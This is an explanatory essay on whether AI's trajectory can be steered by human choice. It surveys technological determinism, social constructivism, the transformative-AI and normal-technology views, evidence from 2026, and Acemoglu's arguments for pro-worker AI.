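# Is AI's course a matter of human choice? The debate over steering a civilisational transformation

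## What do people mean when they ask whether AI can be steered?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that until recently only people could do, such as understanding language, writing software and doing research. Many people who build, study and govern AI expect it to bring a civilisational transformation, a change on the scale of farming or industry in how people produce, govern and live. They disagree about whether people can steer this change. Some think its course depends on human choices, while others think physics, profit and rivalry between companies and states mostly determine it. Historians, philosophers and sociologists argued over the same question about bicycles and power stations long before AI, and much of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from their work.

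A technology's trajectory is what people build, in what order and how quickly, and what they do with it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, traced much of the public dispute over AI to different assumptions about trajectory. They contrasted "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will inevitably change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. In their account, the two camps disagree less about the machines than about the history and future of technological change. Predicting where AI is heading is different from claiming that people can or cannot change its course, and a person can be confident about either one while having no opinion on the other.

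Steering means deliberately changing whether a technology develops, how fast, in what form or for what use. The millions of people who pay for a chatbot affect AI's trajectory because their money funds the next model, but they are not steering it, because that is not their aim. A law that forbids a product no company would have made is not steering either, because it changes nothing. Steering does not require full control or a good outcome, so a government that invests heavily in autonomous weapons is also steering.

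### Whether, pace, direction and use

The definition contains four targets. The most basic is whether anyone builds the technology at all. A treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, would aim at this.

Pace is the speed of development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up.

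Direction covers the kind of technology that people develop and the order in which its parts arrive. *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose makers prioritised efficiency and access in a field dominated by scale and closed systems. The paper treats this as proof that the industry's dominant approach is only one of many. The example falls short of proof because DeepSeek's engineers worked under American limits on chip exports, and scarcity may explain their focus on efficiency as well as any choice of values does.

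Use is what people do with AI systems once they exist. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), five researchers with sharply different expectations of AI agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Their extreme cases included nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.

The targets partly overlap. A slowdown that lasts long enough becomes a decision not to build, and a ban on the most profitable uses will probably slow development by reducing its funding. They are still worth distinguishing because people who agree about one often disagree about another. Amodei argues against not building AI because he thinks that would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but he also calls building it too fast reckless. A campaigner for a permanent ban could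 agree with everything Amodei wrote about pace and still disagree with him about whether to build.

The five researchers in Asterisk divide over a different question, how fast AI will change society. Three of them helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. The other two wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change, as with electricity and the internet. All five agreed on keeping AI away from critical systems and on requiring developers to be open about their safety measures. But the *AI 2027* group thought it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that the systems were safe.

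### Determinism and social construction

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely shapes society. A determinist might say that once metalworking and the knowledge of pressure had advanced far enough, somebody was bound to build a steam engine, and the factory and the industrial city followed. Versions of the view differ over where the logic comes from. The political scientist Allan Dafoe attributes it to military and economic competition, while the AI company Mechanize has argued that discoveries become possible in an order that nobody chooses.

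*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on scenarios of AI catastrophe, grants that determinism usefully draws attention to hard limits, such as energy, that will bind any future system. But it objects that determinist scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in real societies people fight back and their resistance changes society's course.

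Almost nobody defends pure determinism. *Machinations on Politics and Technology* calls it a doctrine that "haunts discussions of technology, without anyone altogether believing in it".

The opposing view, the social construction of technology, holds that social groups, interests and institutions shape what people build and what it becomes. Pinch and Bijker set it out in its founding paper, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using a method from the sociology of science. Sociologists in that field had adopted a rule of symmetry, which requires them to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. X-rays exist and N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903, do not, but a sociologist following the rule has to give a social explanation in both cases and may not say that scientists accepted X-rays because they were real. When the rule is applied to machines,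 a historian may not say that a design won because it worked better.

*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* describes the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as seen by its producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. Its height and danger were part of the appeal for the young men, but made it a bad machine to many others. There was no single answer to whether the high-wheeler "worked", because the groups did not share a standard.

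In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey explains that a relevant social group is made up of people who share an interest in an artefact and a way of seeing it. An artefact has interpretive flexibility as long as these groups can still interpret it differently. Closure comes when they settle on one interpretation, after which the design stabilises and people stop arguing about it. On this account, development could have gone differently at many points, and intervention matters most before closure.

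Brey also separates a strong version of the theory from a mild one. Strong constructivists attribute no properties or effects to technologies themselves. Mild constructivists hold that social factors are among several that shape technology, and that technologies have real effects. A strong constructivist could not say that a language model spread because it was more capable than its rivals, which is a serious weakness when the theory is applied to AI, where capability plainly drives adoption. Mild constructivists can take capability into account and still ask who decided which capabilities to pursue.

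The political theorist Langdon Winner, whose objections Brey reviews, complained that constructivists study the groups that take part in designing a technology and overlook those who are affected by it but excluded from its design. Winner also argued that they miss causes deeper than any group's manoeuvres. Brey regards most of Winner's criticisms as complaints about narrow scope, and only the one about deeper causes as a challenge to the method. That challenge is serious because constructivists mostly write close studies of single artefacts, and, as *Machinations on Politics and Technology* observes, human agency is harder to demonstrate on a larger scale and over a longer term. Riders and makers may well have decided the shape of the bicycle, but it does not follow that anyone decided whether industrial countries would get some form of cheap personal transport. So when Tudge and Schmitt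 report that scholars have "conclusively rejected" determinism, this is well supported for the pure doctrine but much less so for the claim that large-scale trends are beyond anyone's choice.

### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about AI and inevitability often conflate three claims: that technology shapes society, that it develops by its own logic, and that nobody can alter the result. The first claim does not imply the second, and the second does not imply the third.

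In October 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture on AI and the working class. Gregg Zachary, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), treats the lecture as an example of determinism, since Sanders says that everybody expects AI to have a transformative impact and, on Zachary's reading, describes it as a force acting on people from outside. Zachary worries more broadly that politicians and engineers now talk only of "guardrails" around AI, never of designing a humane "motor" for it. But Sanders went on to propose a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, along with higher taxes on the wealthy, and said that the goal was to make the technology serve human needs. He firmly believes that technology shapes society and takes the arrival of AI more or less as given, but he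 thinks people can still change its effects.

The opposite error appeared in United States Senate hearings on AI oversight. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines these hearings, held in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often argued that limits on AI's spread were neither possible nor desirable because AI was unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, since anyone could obtain the algorithms and send software around the world at the press of a button. Even if Dally was right about existing software, the pace, design and permitted uses of the next generation would remain open, and "not possible" and "not desirable" would still need separate arguments. "Nobody can stop this" is also a different claim from "nobody will", which is a prediction about people's choices that they can prove wrong by choosing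 differently.

Researchers who study these narratives sometimes ask whether a text as a whole depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), for instance, includes this question in its scheme. Sanders's lecture does both, which is a reason to ask the question separately for each target.

Something can be socially constructed and still be hard to change. Languages and market prices are entirely social products, yet hardly anyone can change either at will. The constructivists Tudge and Schmitt argue that if technology is socially constructed, "then it can be reconstructed". They may be right that it can be, but this doesn't follow from its being socially constructed.

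### Forces that nobody chose

*The Choice Transition*, a 2024 essay on what drives long-run history, offers a useful way of sorting explanations for how people produce outcomes that nobody chose. It observes that the modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, does not look much like what people in the 1870s presumably hoped for. It then groups the forces other than deliberate choice that shape the long run into three categories, while noting that the boundaries between them are not clean.

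Some forces are past choices that have become hard to change. People designed legal frameworks, political institutions and corporations that now operate in circumstances their designers did not foresee. For example, a company law that rewards directors for pursuing profit affects AI, although its drafters had never heard of AI.

Other forces emerge when very many people interact, without anyone choosing them. The essay's examples are markets, arms races and the spread of ideas that happen to be good at spreading. Many individual preferences for meat led, through the market, to factory farms that plenty of meat-eaters find repugnant. In AI, the obvious candidate is a race in which each developer or state speeds up because it expects its rivals to.

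Natural constraints also limit what people can choose. People have to eat, other planets are hard to reach, and people have so far worked out how to build solar panels but not a cost-effective fusion reactor. Voting can't change these constraints, but they usually leave some room for choice. In *The Technium*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar point about a person's life. Genes and upbringing limit how fast someone can run, but within those limits the person still chooses whether to run faster than before.

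Sorting these forces helps because each kind calls for a different remedy. A legislature can, with effort, rewrite an old law. A race that nobody chose ends only if the participants find a way to stop together. People can only plan around a limit set by physics.

*The Choice Transition* contrasts all of these with "deliberate steering", which it defines as effort on behalf of large-scale preferences, farsighted enough to anticipate how future forces will interact. This is much more demanding than steering in the ordinary sense. A city council that stops its police from using facial recognition is steering the use of AI, even if no councillor has thought about the ban's later effects. For deliberate steering to become the dominant force in history, some agent or coalition with enough power would have to understand new forces before they take hold, care about long-term consequences, and coordinate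 well enough to act. *The Choice Transition* judges that the world falls far short on all three counts, but describes the shortfall as one of degree. People have made large attempts before, such as the American constitution, the abolition of slavery and the campaigns against climate change. Some largely succeeded, and all had important consequences that nobody expected.

The idea does not require a single ruler. Many factions with competing aims would qualify if they could foresee trouble and agree to avoid it, and the essay counts a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate as one possible form. The philosopher William MacAskill considers what happens without any such capacity, warning in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) that people who lack a positive vision risk ending up with whatever markets and geopolitics produce.

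### Nobody, or just not you?

People who say "AI cannot be steered" may mean that no person or group, however large, could change its course. More often they mean that some particular person or group could not. The two claims are easy to confuse because the narrower one is often true.

If a researcher refuses to work on a dangerous system, the company hires somebody else, and the system arrives perhaps a few weeks late. According to the replaceability argument, building a risky technology therefore does no harm, because others would build it anyway. Even if that is true of one researcher, we can infer little from it about the company, which can delay its own system. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off a training run while its chief executive asked for legislation. The delay and the request are connected,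 because a firm controls its own pace but needs the state to control its competitors'. A state can bind every firm on its territory, but not those abroad. If all the capable states acted together, they would have no outside rival to worry about, but they would have to reach an agreement and check that everyone kept it.

So even if people are each powerless alone, it doesn't follow that they are powerless together. Humanity might be able in principle to halt a technology, but that doesn't give any single engineer or prime minister the means to do it.

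Who ought to act also depends on the level, and people who agree that AI can be steered tend to disagree about this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives feed a race to the bottom and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, especially when the proposal comes from the head of the company that Karpf thought was winning the race. Tudge and Schmitt add a reason to be suspicious of the word "nobody". They argue that determinism is convenient for the few who hold power through technology, because it makes their own choices look inevitable.

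Different targets also require action at different levels. A hospital can decide by itself not to let an AI system make diagnoses, and its decision holds there whatever other hospitals do. Changing the pace of the whole field requires action by the few leading companies or the governments with authority over them. Keeping a technology from existing anywhere requires the widest cooperation, because the effort fails if even one capable developer carries on.

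## Is AI a change of civilisation or a technology like others?

The kind of change AI brings determines who would have to act to steer it, and how soon. If AI remakes society within a few years, whoever runs the leading companies and governments at the time will make the decisions that matter. If it spreads the way electricity did, employers, regulators and voters will have decades to shape it. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a podcast interview, contrasts the view of AI as an "alien mind", for which historical analogies fail, with the view that it is close enough to past revolutions that people already have a road map.

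### Comparisons with farming and industry

The idea that machines might leave human society behind is older than the AI industry. As Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the mathematician Irving John Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines. He predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". People now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

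*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky developed this working definition while helping the Open Philanthropy Project, a philanthropic funder, decide where to spend its money. Karnofsky noted that both revolutions seem to have come largely from technologies and ideas that people used their intelligence to develop, and that one of them happened within the past 300 years or so. These two examples show that such a transition is possible, but they are too few to establish how fast the next one would happen.

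The definition sets a much higher bar than the word "transformative" suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of AI surveillance, which might permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent but would still fall far short of the industrial revolution.

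Historians could apply Karnofsky's definition only after the event, so Karnofsky added a second one that people could test sooner. Under its most concrete condition, AI is transformative once it can do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016, without human help and at roughly the cost of human workers. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. Whether AI has met the condition can be tested, although neither outcome would refute a forecast of 10%. The condition covers only what AI can do, not whether employers use it. Karnofsky thought the ability would probably be enough to transform the economy, and much of the later dispute is about whether it would be.

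Karnofsky later wrote a series of blog essays about whether this is the most important century in history, a theme of the podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky*. People can check the premise that AI able to do most of the work of science will arrive this century, but nobody alive can check a claim about the importance of the whole century.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the change to growing up in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He meant that the technology's arrival was inevitable, not its outcome. He called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good. Of the four targets of steering, he treats whether to build AI as settled and the other three as open.

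The essay is more specific than most writing of its kind. It defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system might be only one or two years away, though possibly much further, and saw a very strong chance of it within the next few years. He also suggested that one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within one or two years. People will know by early 2028 whether the one-to-two-year forecasts were right.

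### AI as normal technology

The best-known rival view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its transformative effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that, going by the history they describe, it is normal for a major technology to produce financial bubbles and monopolies, put people out of work, and go through a chaotic period for safety before regulation catches up.

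In their argument for slowness, they separate three things that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is turning those methods into usable products. Diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy, as individuals first learn to use them and organisations and laws later change to suit them. Narayanan illustrates the sequence with software in slides that share the essay's title. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with it, and later adaptation might one day mean software tailored to each person.

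Each stage has its own speed limit. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after only three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. At the time of the comparison, the cars had been in development for about 20 years and still did not drive on freeways or in snow, because every step needed trials on real roads. Ajeya Cotra, talking to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, identified two causes of delay: developers have to wait for real-world failures before they can learn from them, and members of the public may not want to be guinea pigs. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) adds the example of hospital software for predicting sepsis, although the article describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

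Institutions can be even slower. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

On this view, slow diffusion matters for steering because AI does good and harm when people deploy it, and many people have a say in that. Suppose a company trains a model that reads medical scans better than any doctor. Another firm then has to build a product around it, a regulator has to approve the product, a hospital has to buy it, an insurer has to pay, and radiologists have to change how they work. Any of them can refuse, delay or attach conditions without having influenced the model's training, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think people need not worry so much about how fast capabilities grow.

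However, the chain is less secure than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that diffusion would stay slow wherever mistakes are costly, because safety rules already impose strong limits. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points to July 2025, when the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot and the chatbot declared itself "MechaHitler". One reckless release is weak evidence about hospitals and power stations, but it shows that a company can put AI in front of a vast audience without any of the checks in the scan example.

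Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse therefore depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Someone could accept everything they say about jobs and still doubt what they say about safety, as Thompson does.

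Delay helps people steer AI only if they use the time. The inertia that keeps old equipment in control towers can also keep a legislature from passing a sensible law on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer fewer dated predictions than their opponents, and think detailed scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. When people asked them in 2025 what 2027 would look like, they said pretty much like 2025. They also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, so a clear AI lead in either would count against them.

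### The evidence at the end of 2026

AI's abilities have grown about as fast as the believers in transformation expected. In January 2026 Amodei said only that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that in November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) placed the proof in a ten-day run of results that included conjectures solved by a 16-year-old working on a laptop, but noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

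Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in their guide that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of the thesis, just as disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 should not have made them less sceptical, because the thesis is about effects on society. Mathematics fits their account quite well. A proof needs no road trials, licence or customers, so it is closer to chess than to driving. But they also wrote that AI can far surpass human performance in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, and their example was chess. Settling a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for 167 years is a large addition to that list.

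More than a billion people now use AI, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much a technology has changed their work. Narayanan's slides cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures date from 2024 and are surely too low now, but the distinction between the number of users and the amount of use still holds. In November 2026 Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. The wider economy also looked ordinary when Thompson examined it in the spring. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

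The speed limits should be weakest in AI research, because a company that invents a model is also its first user and needs nobody's approval to let it write code. The *AI 2027* group told Asterisk that they expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates this research. So far the companies' own evidence conflicts. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet by late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

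Salvaggio describes a November report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as earlier trends would have predicted for two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio is suspicious of the report, with some reason. Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public, and removed what METR considered the most useful evidence from the published version. Still, the pace of progress could have doubled at Anthropic and stayed steady at another company, since the two may use AI differently and measure progress differently. Neither result would mean that AI is building its successors alone.

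Expert forecasts also differ. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, while the "minimal" version only has to do what people typically can. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation, when the economy would no longer need human workers, was 2040. Legg and Erdil are forecasting different events, so they could both be right. In that case, full automation would arrive about a dozen years after minimal AGI.

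On present evidence, believers in transformation have been more accurate about what AI can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor have been more accurate about how quickly it changes life outside the laboratory. The pace so far could be a poor basis for prediction if self-improvement takes off, and the normal-technology view has shifted on this point. In 2025 the guide said that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, but still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

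The same lecture described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is what Karnofsky's first definition requires. So the two sides now largely agree on how large the change will be, but disagree about how quickly it will come and whether people will stay in charge of it. Even a slow change can be profound, as the adoption of farming was. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by the Substack writer oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but says AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

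### A short window or a long adjustment

If powerful AI is a few years away and will improve itself, the decisions that matter are how fast to develop it and whether to build the most dangerous systems at all. A handful of companies and the governments of the United States and China would make most of them. Ordinary lawmaking might be too slow, and a mistake might be permanent. People who hold this view focus on the companies' safety practices and on agreements between governments. Not all of them want drastic measures immediately. In January, Amodei argued for limited, "surgical" rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger.

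If the change takes decades, steering AI mostly means shaping how it is used, and much of that is routine work for regulators, courts, unions, professional bodies and school boards. Kapoor and Narayanan favour what they call resilience, meaning defences spread across society that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They set a high bar for interventions that restrict people on the basis of anticipated harm, place the burden on companies that did not cause the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedure. As a warning, they cite the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy and even military force. That effort could work to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas, they argue, the main techniques of AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument does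 not extend to laws against the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Acting on either view would do harm if that view turned out to be wrong. A government that expects an intelligence explosion might confine advanced AI to a few approved firms. If the explosion never comes, it will have created a cartel and kept useful tools from everyone else. A government that expects a long adjustment might work on hospitals and schools and leave the laboratories alone, then find it is too late to make the choice it most needed to make. Some measures make sense on both views, such as better defences against cyberattacks and independent measurement of how far AI has automated AI research, which would show which situation the world is in.

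### Who is "humanity"?

Some critics think that both views are too general, because talk of "humanity" facing a test or "civilisation" having to choose leaves out who is choosing and who will bear the consequences. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema from December 2025, O'Sullivan argues that talk of a coming superintelligence turns political questions about corporate accountability, surveillance and work into abstract puzzles about machine minds, and makes the companies building the systems look like reluctant guardians of the species. Meanwhile, software times the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and moderators in poorer countries view images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them. O'Sullivan writes that private firms will keep the gains if the investment boom succeeds, but the public will bear much of the cost of the data centres if it fails.

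Amodei's essay gives some grounds for this criticism because its wording blurs the question of who decides. He writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without saying who is handing it over or which people will hold it. The first to hold it are the owners and managers of a few companies, including his own. But Amodei does not ignore the question, since he lists among the main dangers that a dictator or a rogue company might use AI to seize power and that AI might radically concentrate wealth.

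O'Sullivan's further claim, that fear of future AI draws attention away from present harms, is more doubtful. Kapoor and Narayanan once believed it but wrote in 2024 that they no longer did, because concern about safety had made AI a priority for policymakers, who then paid more attention to civil rights too. The essay's dismissal of AGI as speculation is also less convincing a year later. O'Sullivan's main point still holds, because it does not depend on whether AGI arrives. Citizens can reasonably demand a say over predictive policing, or over the building of AGI itself, whatever they believe about when AGI will arrive.

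Other critics object to the adjectives used to describe AI. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling a machine "superhuman" because it solves problems faster. Vallor argues that the word implies that problem-solving is all there is to being human, and so leads people to undervalue their own agency. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related complaint in *The AI Con* (2025), where they present predictions of AI salvation and AI doom as two versions of the same hype. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) treats even the milder word "normal" as a rhetorical move.

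Defenders of broad terms such as "humanity" reply that AI's effects could be broad enough to justify them. If AI helped someone to start a pandemic, or left most people without paid work, it would be misleading to describe the result as a problem for warehouse staff or for shareholders. That is a good reason to use "humanity" for everyone who would live with the consequences, but a much weaker reason to use it for whoever makes the decisions, because humanity as a whole does not vote on them. A claim such as "humanity must decide how fast to go" can be debated only if the speaker specifies which company, legislature or group of states should decide, and what say everyone else would have.

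## Why do some say AI's course depends on human choices, and who is then responsible?

Writers who argue hardest for steering AI usually say who should act: employers, chip makers, legislators or the researchers who train the models. But they tend to sum up their case by saying that AI's course "depends on us", which can be a causal claim, a moral claim or a call to action.

As a causal claim, the statement that AI's course depends on human choices means that AI would develop differently if certain people chose differently. Evidence for it has to compare cases, such as two countries that had the same machines but different laws and ended up with different results, or a technology that changed course after a government changed its policy. Showing that people made decisions along the way is not enough, because people also make decisions in a race that none of them can stop.

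As a moral claim, "AI's course depends on human choices" means that certain people have a duty to prevent a bad outcome and would deserve blame if it happened. To support this claim, we need to know how much influence they had, what they knew about the danger, and whether they could have acted differently without too great a sacrifice. They can be to blame even if they didn't control the outcome. Someone who joins a mob, for example, shares the blame for what it does, even if it would have done the same without them.

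An exhortation is neither true nor false, so it should be judged by whether people act on it and whether their actions help. A coach may be wise to tell a losing team that it can still win, even when the odds are poor. But a stirring appeal to human agency is not evidence that people have that agency.

### How institutions shape what machines do to workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have developed the causal claim furthest. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they write that whether new technologies bring widespread prosperity is "an economic, social, and political choice" (quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*). Acemoglu explained their reasoning in a UNESCO lecture, which Le Grand Continent published as *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024).

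Acemoglu and Johnson reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology automatically makes workers better off. On this view, a better machine lets a firm produce more from the same inputs, so the firm expands and hires more people, and competition for workers pushes up wages. Acemoglu accepts that this often happens, but thinks it can break down at the hiring or wage stage.

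Firms decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. Average productivity is output per existing worker. The two often rise together, but automation can raise average productivity without raising marginal productivity. Acemoglu illustrates this with a joke about a future factory staffed by one man and his dog. The man's job is to feed the dog, and the dog's job is to keep the man away from the equipment. If the equipment became twice as productive, output per worker would double, but the owner would have no reason to hire a second man. Machines increase the demand for labour when they also create new tasks in which people add to output.

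Even when firms want more labour, workers gain only if they can bargain or leave. Medieval windmills made some tasks more than ten times as productive, but the nobles and clergy who monopolised the mills kept the gains, because peasants owed them labour and could not work elsewhere.

Acemoglu's main modern example is the car industry. Henry Ford's early factories automated a lot of work, but employment boomed because mass production also needed people for maintenance, engineering, accounting and clerical work. Unions later won workers a share of the gains, partly through sit-down strikes. In recent decades carmakers have installed robots without creating comparable new tasks, and American unions have become much weaker. Besides technology, Acemoglu blames President Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers, which encouraged other employers to take a harder line, and Milton Friedman's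 doctrine that a company's only social responsibility is to its shareholders.

This history shows that automation can have very different effects on workers, but Ford is an awkward example of deliberate steering. As Acemoglu says, Ford was no friend of labour and created the new tasks because they were profitable. The unions acted deliberately, but mainly to improve pay and conditions rather than to influence which machines engineers invented.

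Sweden is better evidence. Wage inequality fell there during part of the period when it rose in the United States, although both countries had the same technologies and faced the same global markets. So national institutions can apparently change how a country uses technology and shares the gains. The comparison doesn't show whether Sweden could have changed the pace or direction of invention. For evidence on that, Acemoglu turns to renewable energy, which he says produced electricity at 20 times the cost of fossil fuels around 2000 and became cheaper after years of subsidy, regulation and public pressure.

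### Acemoglu's choices for AI

In Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025), Acemoglu lists four choices that he thinks people are making about AI, mostly without public debate. Developers can aim for AGI or for tools that extend what people can do, as the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider hoped in 1960. They can design products to take over workers' tasks or to give workers new ones. They can build huge general-purpose models or specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Countries can develop AI in conflict with one another or while sharing some information and rules.

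Acemoglu believes the industry has chosen AGI, automation, giant models and rivalry, and that these choices reinforce one another. A company that expects to build a human-level machine soon has little reason to design tools for the people the machine will replace. Governments also have little reason to cooperate if they expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

Acemoglu attributes the industry's choices to money and ideology. Technology companies know how to profit from automation and advertising, and they collect much of their data without paying for it. Many of their leaders also believe that machines should surpass people. He suspects that this belief often conceals a wish for the few who control the machines to rule everyone else. That accusation is much harder to prove than the commercial explanation, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

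Recent developments have weakened Acemoglu's case for specialised models. In June 2025 he wrote that general models had produced few applications beyond coding that looked particularly useful to businesses. Since then people have used general models to settle open conjectures in mathematics. If general models also turn out to be the best at specialised work, giving them up will mean losing more than he assumed.

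Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) discuss the choice between automating tasks and creating them more fully in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. To illustrate, they imagine two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job. The second helps a trained technician by analysing photographs and diagnostic data, suggesting tests, filling in forms and generating practice cases. Both would keep planes flying, but the first would make a mechanic's training nearly worthless, while the second would make it more valuable.

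Acemoglu and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in such assistants because automation looks more profitable and because computer scientists treat AGI as their highest goal. Their remedies include public investment in AI for health care and education, changes to the tax code, stronger competition policy, a greater say for workers, and protection against firms that take workers' expertise without paying for it.

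The economist Joshua Gans complained that after reading the paper he still did not know what pro-worker AI was. The aircraft example shows why the term is hard to define. The step-by-step guide harms certified mechanics, but it could give a job to another worker who could never have afforded the training. The three economists partly concede the point, since they call only one of their five kinds of technological change, the creation of new tasks, unambiguously pro-worker.

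*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, objects that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and result from millions of business decisions, not from a plan made in Washington. This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but those business decisions already respond to policy. Acemoglu points out that the tax code often favours income from capital over income from work, which encourages firms to automate. A legislature can remove that advantage without predicting future inventions. Critics on the left want more. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against The Economist but calls his proposals "all too vague".

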